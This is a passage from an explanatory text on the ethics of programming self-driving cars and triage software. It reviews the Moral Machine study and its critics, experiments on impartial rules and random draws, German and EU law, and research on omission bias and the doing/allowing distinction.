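Paulo and colleagues, in their chapter on the use and abuse of moral preferences, list all nine effects. The last column of the table converts each effect into the approximate share of choices that went the favoured way:

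| Favoured | Over | Average effect | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters | Fewer characters | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Younger | Older | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Crossing legally | Crossing illegally | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher status | Lower status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fit | Large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Female | Male | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
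| Staying on course | Swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Awad and colleagues call the top three preferences "essential building blocks for machine ethics", or at least essential topics for policymakers. They consider the preferences about pedestrians and swerving too weak to matter much for policy.

Almost half a million visitors also filled in a survey about their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed an effect or changed one by as much as 0.1. For example, men favoured female characters, though less strongly than women did.

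Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and described each by the strength of its nine preferences. An algorithm then grouped similar countries into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with a history of French influence. The preferences for younger and for higher-status characters were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, which also had stronger preferences for women and fit people. The clusters agreed closely on only two attributes, the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and the moderate preference for people who cross legally.

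Some of this variation correlates with social conditions. Participants in countries with greater economic inequality treated executives and homeless people more unequally. Those from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving more people, while those from collectivistic cultures, which stress respect for older people, had a weaker preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues warn that this cultural difference may be an obstacle to a universal machine ethics, because the preferences about numbers and age are arguably the two that matter most to policymakers. The participants were volunteers who found the site themselves, so they may not be representative of their countries.

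### Age against numbers

Awad and colleagues open their paper by asking whether a car should swerve into one jaywalking teenager to spare its three elderly passengers. A rule for such a case has to specify how many elderly people outweigh one teenager. The effects of number (0.51) and age (0.49) come from separate sets of dilemmas, so they are not two nearly equal weights in a single calculation.

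In every dilemma about age, there are equally many people on each side. In every dilemma about numbers, the two sides start with identical characters and one side gets extra ones. Suppose one visitor always saves the larger group and uses age only to break ties, while another would save a child over any number of old people and saves the larger group only when this does not mean that more children die. If they agree about everything else, they give the same answers in all twelve of these dilemmas, even though they would program the car in opposite ways for cases where age and number conflict. Only the random thirteenth dilemma can include such a conflict, so only that one could distinguish the two visitors.

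The design shows how people weigh age against the three attributes that vary in every dilemma. For example, a dilemma can pit a child crossing on red against an old man crossing on green. But a programmer can't tell from the nine effects how many old people's lives count as much as one child's.

Even the ranking of the effects depends on which groups the designers put against each other. Awad and colleagues later added some dilemmas in which similar groups faced each other, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, sex, fitness and status while leaving the effect of number unchanged. The effect of age would then drop to about 0.25, below that of obedience to the law and well below that of number.

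### The missing third option

The Moral Machine is a forced-choice experiment, so a visitor who thinks the car should ignore age can't say so. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine found a preference for inequality because visitors couldn't choose equality.

They put the questions separately to 2,352 people from roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose between two policies, such as killing elderly people to save children and killing children to save elderly people. The other half could also say that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally. The results for three of the attributes were:

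| Policy | Share when forced to choose | Share with a third option | Share choosing equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save children rather than elderly people | 96.1% | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| Save women rather than men | 87.7% | At most 2.1% | 97.9% |
| Save more people rather than fewer | 99.6% | 60.0% | 39.7% |

When people were forced to choose, their answers favored the same groups as those in the Moral Machine, and Bigman and Gray regard the results as a close match. But the preferences differed considerably in size. For example, 87.7% of people forced to choose saved the women, compared with about 56% of choices in the Moral Machine. In the Moral Machine, something besides sex always varied, and visitors judged a particular accident rather than a policy on men and women. More important for the objection, almost nobody who was free to refuse the question about sex wanted the car to save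 women.

Awad and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature*, pointing out that the first two answers mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Bigman and Gray could just as accurately have offered a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and fewer people might have chosen it. Paulo and colleagues similarly worry in their chapter that some participants may have assumed that nobody dies if the car treats everyone equally.

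The results for numbers support this suspicion. If equal treatment means a coin toss, the car kills the larger group half the time, but only 0.3% of participants said they wanted to save fewer people. Some of the 39.7% would presumably have answered differently if they had seen what their choice involved.

Bigman and Gray had anticipated the problem in a second study, with 843 Americans, where the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the personal feature in question. Support for ignoring age fell to 61.1%, and 38.8% now wanted to save the young, so the wording had mattered, as Awad and colleagues noted. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. On numbers, 81.6% wanted to save more people.

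In Bigman and Gray's third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only what they call structural features, such as the number of people and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered age, sex and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. Bigman and Gray also argue that if the Moral Machine had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, the pooled answers might have revealed a racial bias, but that would hardly mean people want racist cars on the road.

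Awad and colleagues had some evidence of their own about explicit preferences. After finishing a session, visitors to the Moral Machine could use a slider to state their preference on each of the nine attributes. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, with equal treatment in the middle. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equal treatment was the most common answer for sex, fitness, passengers and swerving, where the effects in the dilemmas had also been weak, but not for species, number, age or obedience to the law. Status was the only clear mismatch, since people had favoured higher-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

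However, each slider started roughly where the visitor's earlier choices had put it, not in the middle. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict decisions they had just made, so the sliders are a weaker test than a fresh question would have been.

### What the averages can hide

Awad and colleagues also argued in their reply that visitors who believed the car should ignore age could have answered each dilemma by considering only its other features. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have been close to zero.

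That would be right if nearly everyone had done so, but an average effect can be large even when most people ignore the attribute. Suppose that a share *y* of visitors always spare the younger group, a share *o* always spare the older one, and everybody else ignores age and so spares each group half the time. Then

share of choices sparing the young = *y* + (1 − *y* − *o*)/2

share of choices sparing the old = *o* + (1 − *y* − *o*)/2

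effect of age = *y* − *o*.

In Bigman and Gray's second study, *y* was 38.8% and *o* about 0.1%. A population with those percentages would produce an effect of 0.39 in the Moral Machine, even though six in ten of its members wanted the car to ignore age. The actual effect there was 0.49. By this calculation, the two sets of results on age are much closer than the dispute over them suggests, but the Moral Machine's figure doesn't show that a majority wants age to count.

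The same calculation gives at most 0.07 for sex and 0.15 for status. The Moral Machine's figures were 0.12 for sex, which is fairly close, and 0.35 for status. Status is also the attribute on which slider and dilemma responses differed. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas may have exposed an implicit bias that people would be unhappy to see a car act on. The forced choice was thus most misleading about status, while opinion on age seems to be really divided. The comparison is only rough, because real visitors who ignore an attribute may not split evenly, as the model assumes they do.

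### Leaving the choice to chance

In *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021), the psychologists Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara studied people's anger instead of their choices. According to a summary by Paulo and colleagues in their 2025 experiment, participants were outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular social group deliberately, even when it wasn't the group they favoured. A car that killed at random outraged them less. So someone who would rather spare the child may still object to a car that targets the old.

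Outrage at a prejudiced car doesn't show that people hold machines to a stricter standard than human drivers, because the comparison here is between one machine and another. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does.

If a car should not choose by age or sex, a random draw is an obvious alternative, and a computer can make one instantly and leave a record that others can check. *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) tested how many people want a random draw even when it could do more harm than a deliberate choice. In a German laboratory, students earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task. One member of each group of four then had to decide whether to wipe out the earnings of one other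 member or of the remaining two, or have the computer choose between these outcomes with equal probability.

With real money at stake, 48% of the 50 deciders sacrificed the one person and 46% left the decision to chance. Among the 52 deciders in a version where nobody lost money, the figures were 55.8% and 34.6%. Bodenschatz and colleagues conclude that a random choice is especially appealing when the consequences are real. But with samples this small, the margins of error overlap widely, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

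Deciders were told that they would learn the outcome, so those who chose the random draw could not have done so to stay ignorant of it, but they may have wanted to avoid deciding. To test whether people have moral reasons for choosing the draw, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked another 72 students to divide 100 points among three deciders according to how moral each decision was. Half gave the most points to the decider who had left the outcome to chance, and 45.8% to the one who had sacrificed a single person. Many people therefore approve of a random draw, though the raters were not the deciders and may have had different motives.

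A third study examined the question for machines, with American participants. In the first scenario, 389 people read about an empty self-driving car that must kill either one bystander or two. Of these, 67.6% wanted it to kill the one, but 30.6% wanted a random draw, which would kill 1.5 people on average. In the second scenario, 372 people read about software that could send the only available specialist to one of two patients with Covid-19. One was 50 and had a 75% chance of survival, and the other was 59 and had an 85% chance. A random draw was the most popular choice, at 51.1%. Another 32.0% chose the older patient, and 16.9% chose the younger one.

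Bodenschatz and colleagues expected this increase because people who want to do the most good can still disagree about the second case. Some would go by the years of life each patient stands to gain, and others by the chance of survival. But the two scenarios also differ in their setting, in how many people are at risk and in how much the reader knows about them. Some participants may have wanted the software to ignore age, and some may have found the patients too evenly matched to choose between.

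### Impartiality and the rule it needs

An option to treat people "equally" could mean that the car ignores their personal features, that it gives them the same chance, or perhaps just that it stays in its lane. Paulo and colleagues think that earlier researchers failed to distinguish these meanings. They argue that the participants shared a desire for impartiality in the philosopher Bernard Gert's sense. Gert calls a choice impartial if a certain sort of consideration does not influence it, so an impartial choice is always impartial *with respect to* something, such as sex.

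A rule can be impartial without giving people equal chances of survival. Suppose a car is heading toward a woman and could swerve and kill a man instead. A rule that the car never swerves is impartial, because it would give the same answer if the two changed places. Yet under this rule the woman is certain to die and the man is certain to survive. A coin toss would also be impartial, and it would give them equal chances.

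Paulo and colleagues mention a looser notion of impartiality, which excludes only morally irrelevant differences. Someone could then save a doctor rather than a criminal and still claim to be impartial by arguing that doctors do more for society. The looser notion requires an agreed list of relevant differences, and the dispute over the Moral Machine is largely about what belongs on that list. With the stricter notion, a programmer can check whether a rule is impartial by changing the victims' ages or sexes and seeing whether the output changes.

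Their experiment gave participants a third option that followed a specific impartial rule. Across all nine vignettes, people chose this option 68% of the time: 76% when the rule was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate between the two kinds of victim. The share therefore depends on which impartial rule the experimenter offers, and a researcher who offers only a coin toss will underestimate how many people want the car to ignore who the victims are.

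Staying on course was popular here, whereas the preference for not swerving was the weakest of the nine in the Moral Machine. Inaction has a different role in the two experiments. In the Moral Machine, staying on course kills one known group and spares another, so the preference for it competes with every other reason to favour either group. Here it lets participants avoid choosing between a doctor and a homeless person. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people like it because it involves no deliberate decision to kill anyone.

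The victims made an even larger difference than the rule. The impartial options attracted 89.5% of answers when the victims were a man and a woman and 73.5% when they were a doctor and a homeless person. With a child and an elderly person, it was only 41.2%, and the rest of the answers saved the child. The table sets these results beside the earlier ones:

| Feature | Average effect in the Moral Machine | Wanted the car to ignore it (Bigman and Gray's second study) | Chose an impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) |
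|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.12 | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Status | 0.35 | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | 0.49 | 61.1% | 41.2% |

All three studies found the same order of features, with people objecting most to a car that distinguishes between men and women and least to one that distinguishes by age. The studies differ on whether most people want age to count at all. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 77.3% wanted equal treatment for young and old, almost twice the share in the last column.

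The 2025 sample was only 102 people from an online panel. Even if each participant gave the same answer to all three questions about age, the margin of error on 41.2% would be about ten percentage points, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Paulo and colleagues suspect that the framing does. Bigman and Gray had asked directly about equal treatment or ignoring age, whereas participants in the newer experiment had to accept a particular rule, such as alternating between children and old people. Support for ignoring age seems to shrink as the third option becomes more concrete. This makes it harder to find a stable public view on age to build into a program, which needs a concrete rule.

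Age may also divide people because it affects how much they lose by dying, whereas sex makes no comparable difference. By the quality-adjusted life year calculation in the previous section, someone who dies at twenty loses more than someone who dies at sixty. If the strength of a claim depends on how much a person stands to lose, the younger person has the stronger claim, even if young people don't matter more. A programmer therefore can't both be impartial about age and weigh deaths by the years lost. None of these experiments shows whether the participants who saved the child were thinking of the years ahead or of something else, such as the child's innocence.

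Where people want impartiality, the most popular rule, staying on course, is not always a good one. In the case of the mother and her child from the opening section, never swerving leads to an extra death and benefits no one. But Paulo and colleagues asked only about pairs in which exactly one person dies either way. They did not ask whether people who prefer staying on course would still do so when swerving could reduce the number of deaths, or would accept a coin toss instead.

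### The law on personal characteristics

In 2017 a German government commission, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, published ethical rules for self-driving cars. In 2018 Awad and colleagues described them as the only official guidelines so far on how such cars should make ethical choices. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life in a dilemma, which agrees with the strongest preference in the Moral Machine. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, but leaves open the possibility of programming cars to sacrifice a few people to save many.

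Bigman and Gray cite rule 9 as expressing the preference for equality that they found. Awad and colleagues say the rule conflicts with the wish to spare the young. They don't conclude that governments should give in to that wish, but they think officials who deny children a special status will have to explain why and should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children in a dilemma.

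Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving made part of this binding law. It requires a vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The European Union adopted a similar prohibition in 2022 in its type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles, which sets the conditions a model must meet before manufacturers can sell it. The regulation also bars a vehicle from putting its passengers' lives above those of people outside it.

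These provisions are impartial in Gert's sense, so manufacturers still have to choose a decision rule for the car. Paulo and colleagues, in a chapter published after the German act, still call the regulation of moral dilemmas ambiguous. The prohibition matches what most people in the experiments want on sex and status. On age, it agrees with the majority in Bigman and Gray's studies but conflicts with the majority in the 2025 experiment.

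German criminal law doesn't clearly fill the gap either. Paulo and colleagues explain that on a conservative reading, killing one person to save another is at best excusable, meaning illegal but unpunished, and only for someone whose own life is at stake. If that reading also governed how manufacturers program cars, a car might have to let two people die when it could have killed one and saved the other, as in the case of the mother and child. Paulo and colleagues think this is a serious drawback of keeping the law "blameless", because car traffic, unlike shipwreck, is part of everyday life. A more progressive reading might justify killing one to save the other. They also suggest that under European human rights law, a state's duty to protect life could even require the state to make the car save one of the two.

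A ban on weighing personal characteristics doesn't obviously cover crossing on red, because that is an action, not a characteristic like age or sex. A narrow majority in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted the car to spare people who were obeying the law. Paulo and colleagues allow that people might reject impartiality when a victim helped cause the dilemma. In the Moral Machine, participants from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues suppose that these participants were used to seeing people break rules with little punishment.

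## Doing harm and allowing it

A car that ignores people's age and sex may still have a reason to spare some of them rather than others. Suppose its brakes fail with five pedestrians ahead, and it can miss them only by swerving into one other person. Swerving would hit fewer people. But the doctors and rescuers in the surveys about numbers were choosing whom to help, whereas this car would run into someone who was in no danger until it turned. Many people think this difference matters, but they could be objecting to any of several things, each of which leads to a different rule.

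### Four distinctions

An agent *acts* when she does something, such as pulling a lever, and *omits* an act when she could do it and doesn't. She *does* harm when she starts or directs whatever injures the victim, and *allows* harm when she leaves the victim to a threat that came from elsewhere. The two distinctions usually coincide, but not always. A driver who sees a man in the road and doesn't brake has only omitted an act, yet he does harm by running the man over. A doctor who switches off a ventilator because her patient no longer wants it has acted, but many people would say she allows the illness to kill him.

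Harm is *intended* if the agent aims at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. It is merely *foreseen* if she expects it as a side effect. The doctrine of double effect depends on this distinction.

The *default* is what happens if nobody intervenes. For a car, it is whatever the car does, such as braking in its lane, when no special manoeuvre is triggered. A default can bring about a change. For example, if a library loan ends on Friday unless the borrower renews it, she loses access to the book by doing nothing.

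Foot's tram driver shows why it is risky to equate the distinction between acting and omitting with the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. If he stays on course, he omits to steer away, but in Foot's view he still injures the five men on the track. Thomson's passer-by faces the same two outcomes, but if he leaves the switch alone, he only allows the five to die. Whether a self-driving car that stays on course does harm or only allows it therefore depends largely on whether the car is more like the driver or the passer-by.

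### What the trolley cases separate

In the *footbridge* case, a bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. People are usually less willing to approve of this than of throwing the switch, although both save five at the expense of one. The two cases differ in more than one way, so philosophers and psychologists have built others in between:

| Case | How the one person dies | Does the chooser act? | Does the victim's body stop the trolley? | Does the chooser push him? |
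|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley hits him on a side track | Yes | No | No |
| Footbridge | He lands in front of the trolley | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loop | The trolley hits him on a side track that leads back to the five | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loop with a weight | The same, but a heavy object behind him stops the trolley | Yes | No | No |
| Falling man | He falls off the bridge by accident and the chooser doesn't catch him | No | Yes | No |

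Comparing the footbridge case with the loop case isolates the effect of the push, and comparing the two loop cases isolates the effect of using the man's body. Comparing the loop case with the falling-man case comes close to isolating the effect of the act.

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested three principles, which correspond to the last three columns: harm is worse if someone causes it by acting rather than by omission (the action principle), if it is a means rather than a side effect (the intention principle), and if it involves physical contact with the victim (the contact principle). People generally appealed to action and contact, but not intention, when they explained their judgments. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reports a large web survey in which judgments about when harm is permissible nevertheless fit the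 doctrine of double effect, and varied little with gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* reports that all three principles hold in both Russian and Western samples.

A researcher who only asked people to state their rule for a machine would probably miss the intention principle, because people apply it without mentioning it. Finding it requires comparing their answers across cases.

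The loop, which Thomson thought hardly different from the switch, is awkward for the doctrine of double effect because the rescue now depends on the trolley hitting the man. Frances Kamm offers a way out in *Intricate Ethics* (2007) by distinguishing doing something *in order to* produce an effect from doing it *because* the effect will occur. Her example is a host who throws a party to have fun, but wouldn't if she had to clean up alone. She expects her guests to feel indebted and help. She throws the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Similarly, the passer-by turns the trolley to get it away from the five, but wouldn't if it would then come round the loop and hit them from the other side. He turns it because it will hit the man and stop, but he need not turn it in order to hit him.

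Kamm's distinction would be hard to program, because it depends on the agent's reasons. Software that picks the manoeuvre with the best predicted outcome doesn't separately record which effects were the aim. As a cruder test, a programmer could delete the victim from the simulation and check whether the manoeuvre still saves the others. It does in the switch case, but not in the footbridge or loop cases. The test detects when a rescue depends on hitting someone, but it treats the loop case like the footbridge case, which Kamm wanted to avoid.

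Cars will seldom face a choice about whether to use a person as a means of saving others. A car that swerves around five pedestrians and hits a sixth would save the five just as well if the sixth weren't there. Even a car that stops itself by hitting a parked van with someone asleep inside is using the van rather than the sleeper, as in the loop case where a weight stops the trolley. In most traffic cases, that leaves the difference between acting and not acting.

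### The evidence for omission bias

Some of the earliest experiments on the difference between doing harm and allowing it involved harms other than killing. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, told 57 students about John, a club tennis player who is about to meet a star in a final. John knows that the star is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. In some endings he recommends the dressing, and in others he says nothing while his opponent orders it. Of the students, 65% rated every omission as less bad than either matching act, and only one student rated any omission as worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident protects a neighbour by either lying to the police or keeping quiet, and 68% judged the silence less bad.

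Most of the students who made the distinction said that John played a greater causal role when he spoke. They might also have assumed that he wanted the harm more. In a follow-up, John is about to recommend the dressing when the star orders it himself. Nearly everyone agreed that his intention was the same as when he spoke, and only 10 of these 33 people still judged speaking to be worse. The share may also have dropped because Spranca and colleagues changed the questions and left out the outcome.

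Spranca and colleagues called this tendency *omission bias*, which implies that it is a mistake. They relied partly on the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who argued that nobody can define the difference between acts and omissions in a way that makes it morally important. One proposed difference is that there are far more ways of not warning the star than of recommending the dressing to him, but the number of ways hardly matters. Other philosophers defend the distinction by appealing to intuitions about cases, and Spranca and colleagues object that those intuitions might themselves be biased. This objection leaves open whether the students made a mistake, because the intuitions might instead be evidence that the distinction is important.

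Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the first experiment with 313 Americans. This time each person saw only one ending of a story, so nobody could compare an act with its matching omission. Participants still rated the act worse than the omission, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. They also saw the act as more intentional and more clearly connected to the outcome.

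Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found almost the same effect, *g* = 0.45, again measured in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people who judge a harmful act would rate it worse than the average rating for the omission. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true effect could be slight or large. They found some signs of publication bias (journals may have favored positive results), but the effect survived most corrections for it. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions.

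DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, also found the omission effect for offences ranging from cheating to littering. Injuring someone scored 20.0 for wrongness as an act and 11.8 as an omission. But people's own choices may not match how they judge others. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* reports a laboratory experiment on generosity in which the effect did not appear in people's choices.

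None of this shows how much extra harm people would accept to avoid acting. Spranca and colleagues came closer with a train that starts rolling by accident toward a group of workmen. A mechanic, Sam, can switch it to a track where another group is working. One group has two men and the other three. Participants ranked four versions of Sam's behaviour, and 32 gave usable answers:

- Switching the train toward three men was worse than letting it roll toward three for 21 people, and nobody thought the reverse.
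- Switching it toward two men was worse than letting it roll toward two for nine people, while ten thought the reverse.
- Nine people ranked switching lower in both comparisons. Only two of these nine thought it better to leave the train heading for three men than to switch it toward two, and another two ranked these equally.

The distinction thus affected many rankings, but it seldom outweighed even one additional man at risk.

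### Why one answer can have several causes

Someone who refuses to throw the switch may believe that killing is wrong whatever the benefit, or may dislike intervening in anything. The same two explanations apply to refusing to push the man off the footbridge. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, use the case of the falling man to distinguish them. Someone who follows a norm against harm and in favour of rescue won't push the man but will catch him, whereas someone who dislikes intervening will do neither.

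A willingness to throw the switch is equally ambiguous. People with many psychopathic traits are more inclined to sacrifice the one, probably because they care less about causing harm rather than because they care more about the five.

Gawronski and Ng review a model that distinguishes consequences (*C*), norms (*N*) and a preference for inaction (*I*). The CNI model describes an answer as the result of up to three steps:

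1. With probability *C*, the person goes by consequences and supports acting if it does more good than harm.
2. Otherwise, with probability *N*, she follows the relevant moral norm, such as "don't kill" or "save a life".
3. Otherwise, she chooses inaction with probability *I* and action with probability 1 − *I*, whatever the case is about.

To estimate the three numbers, researchers write each dilemma in four versions. In one example, a hospital director is treating a foreign student who has a contagious virus. In two versions, he can stop the virus from spreading by giving her a medicine that will kill her. In the other two, he can save her life by taking her out of quarantine and sending her home, which could spread the virus. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other.

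*More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* reports estimates of *C* = 0.120, *N* = 0.249 and *I* = 0.451, which are convenient for an example. The probability of reaching the third step and choosing action is

(1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) = 0.880 × 0.751 × 0.549 = 0.363.

The probability of following the norm is (1 − *C*) × *N* = 0.880 × 0.249 = 0.219. The predicted support for acting in each version is then:

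| Version | Who supports acting | Calculation | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the student to stop a deadly virus | Those who go by consequences or prefer action | 0.120 + 0.363 | 48% |
| Kill her to prevent stomach cramps | Those who prefer action | 0.363 | 36% |
| Save her and risk spreading cramps | All except those who prefer inaction | 0.120 + 0.219 + 0.363 | 70% |
| Save her and risk spreading a deadly virus | Those who follow the norm or prefer action | 0.219 + 0.363 | 58% |

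The first version has the structure of the trolley problem. A survey that used only this version would report that 48% of respondents were willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good. According to the model, only 12 of these 48 percentage points come from concern for consequences. The other 36 come from people who would have supported acting in all four versions. Of the 52 points for refusing, 22 come from following the norm and 30 from a preference for inaction.

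*C*, *N* and *I* can also be calculated from the results. The first two versions differ only in their consequences, so subtracting the second result from the first gives *C*. Subtracting the second from the fourth gives (1 − *C*) × *N*, and therefore *N*. The second result then gives *I*. The first version alone would give one equation with three unknowns. For example, a population with *C* = 0.30, *N* = 0.50 and *I* = 0.48 would also support the sacrifice 48% of the time, although it cares much more about both consequences and norms.

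This matters to a programmer who finds that people don't want a car to swerve. If they are following a norm against killing, the norm might apply to the car as well. If they just dislike intervening, the programmer would be copying a human reluctance into a machine that would otherwise lack it.

In data from 702 Polish participants, Gawronski and Ng found that sensitivity to consequences (*C*) predicted answers better in the switch case than in the footbridge case, while sensitivity to norms (*N*) predicted them better in the footbridge case. A preference for inaction (*I*) predicted refusal only in the footbridge case. A swerving car resembles the switch case, so a preference for inaction may play a small part there. However, *I* is also the hardest of the three to measure reliably. When the same people retook the test a month later, their scores correlated at .81 for *C*, .84 for *N* and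 .41 for *I*.

Gawronski and Ng stress that the three numbers describe patterns of answers and can't be used to infer what goes on in people's minds. *CAN Algorithm* mentions theoretical objections to the model by Baron and Goodwin, and adds that 24 dilemmas are too few for reliable estimates about individuals.

### Protecting the worst-off

The CNI model leaves out another possible motive for refusing to sacrifice one person for many, which is an objection to placing so much harm on a single person, whether or not anyone has to act. *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* (Zoh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate this motive from a reluctance to act and from a wish to keep total harm low.

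Researchers told 68 people in South Korea that their choices would decide how long other volunteers had to endure a painful cold-water test. On each trial, a ball rolled toward a lever that sent it either to one person or to a group of three or four. The one person faced at least as many seconds as each member of the group, but never more than the group's total. Participants faced the same 50 choices under three conditions, with the lever pointing to the one person, to the group, or to neither. When it pointed to the one person or the group, the participant could accept that outcome by doing nothing.

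Participants sent the ball to the group 59% of the time, and on average they accepted about 68 seconds of additional pain in total to spare the one person. They chose the group more often when the lever already pointed there, but they did not become correspondingly more willing to let the one person suffer when it pointed at him. Zoh and colleagues conclude that participants had no general preference for the default. However, the default did have some influence when it favoured the option many of them wanted anyway.

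The formula that best fitted the choices can be written as

advantage of choosing the one = (1 − α) × (group's total − one's harm) − α × (one's harm − harm per group member + φ).

The weight α runs from 0, where only the total harm counts, to 1, where only the harm to the worst-off person counts. The number φ adjusts how much extra harm one person may bear. The estimates for the whole sample were α = 0.95 and φ = −10. Suppose one person would suffer for 100 seconds, or three people for 60 seconds each. Harming the one would cause 80 fewer seconds of suffering in total but 40 more for the worst-off person, which φ reduces to 30. The advantage of harming the one is 0.05 × 80 − 0.95 × 30 = −24.5, so the formula favours harming the group. If the one person would suffer for only 70 seconds, the advantage is 0.05 × 110 − 0.95 × 0 = 5.5, so the formula favours harming the one.

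Zoh and colleagues suggest that many earlier findings that seemed to show a rule against harmful action may instead reflect a concern for the worst-off. This explanation is doubtful for the trolley cases. Death is as bad for each of the five as it is for the one, so protecting whoever would be worst off gives no reason to spare the one. With equal harms and the average φ, the formula favours sacrificing him. The experiment is more relevant to accidents in which a car could injure either one person badly or several people slightly. Even there the evidence is limited, because the sample was small and from one country, and Zoh and colleagues had not fixed its size in advance.

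### What an omission is for a machine

Spranca and colleagues list three features that usually distinguish omissions from acts: the agent doesn't move, the harm has another obvious cause, and the harm would have happened even if the agent had been absent or ignorant. By all three tests, when a car's brakes fail and it stays in its lane and kills five people, staying in lane looks like an act. The car is moving, and on a bend it has to steer to stay in its lane. The other obvious cause is the brakes, but they are part of the car. The five people would have lived if the car had been absent.

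The manufacturer programs the car's response beforehand, which strengthens the case for treating every outcome as harm done rather than harm allowed. A human driver who freezes may not have chosen anything, but a manufacturer decides months in advance what the car will do with five people ahead and one to the side. "Stay" and "swerve" are both values that the program can return. On this argument, the manufacturer is in the position of Foot's tram driver and should do the least injury it can.

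A defender of the distinction can reply that an omission planned in advance is still an omission. A hospital with a written policy of not operating on certain patients is still omitting to operate when it follows the policy. A car likewise has a routine, keeping its lane and braking as hard as it can, that runs whether or not the software has recognised a dilemma. Other people rely on this routine, and someone on the pavement can reasonably expect cars to stay off it. If the programmer deletes the emergency swerve, the five people in the lane are still in danger but the person to the side is safe, so the swerve, unlike the routine, exposes someone new to danger.

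The reply shows that a car can have a default, but not that a car that kills people by default has merely allowed them to die. The manufacturer put the car on the road, so it is not a bystander to what happens in the car's lane. The default therefore needs another justification, which could be that it makes cars predictable and protects people who would otherwise be safe. These are good reasons, but it is hard to see why they should outweigh four additional deaths.

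Most people may see it similarly, since the preference for staying on course was weak in the Moral Machine. Cushman and Young (2011) propose that distinctions such as act and omission influence moral judgment through ordinary judgments about cause and intention. If so, people who think a car causes the deaths in its lane as much as those beside it should see little moral difference between staying and swerving. Moral judgment may also influence judgments of intention, since *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* suggests that observers can be readier to assume an act was intentional when it is terrible.

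The hospital's triage software is closer to Thomson's passer-by. When it gives the scarce drug to five patients, the sixth is killed by his illness, however the software was programmed. But the default can be less clear than it is for a car. Suppose the software manages ventilators, and a patient with better prospects arrives when all of them are in use. One hospital might let each patient keep a ventilator unless a doctor reassigns it. Another might release every ventilator after two days unless a doctor renews the patient's claim. With the same patients and machines, doing nothing would leave a patient on the ventilator at the first hospital and take him off it at the second.

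Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, tested how people respond when inaction leads to change, and found that they preferred doing nothing even if it meant losing what they had. The 50 participants chose between pairs of roughly equal options, such as two insurance policies. Sometimes they would keep their present policy unless they asked for the other, and sometimes they would lose it unless they objected. When participants made conflicting choices depending on which option required action, 72% of the conflicts favoured inaction. When only the present option was varied, the conflicts split almost evenly, with 51% favouring the present option.

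If this extends to ventilators, the hospital's choice of default will influence which patients doctors keep alive. A survey can't be neutral either, because it has to describe the software as having some default. Ritov and Baron add that in their earlier work, people preferred acting instead when they saw the decision-maker as responsible for those affected. Doctors clearly have such a responsibility, and car manufacturers arguably do too.

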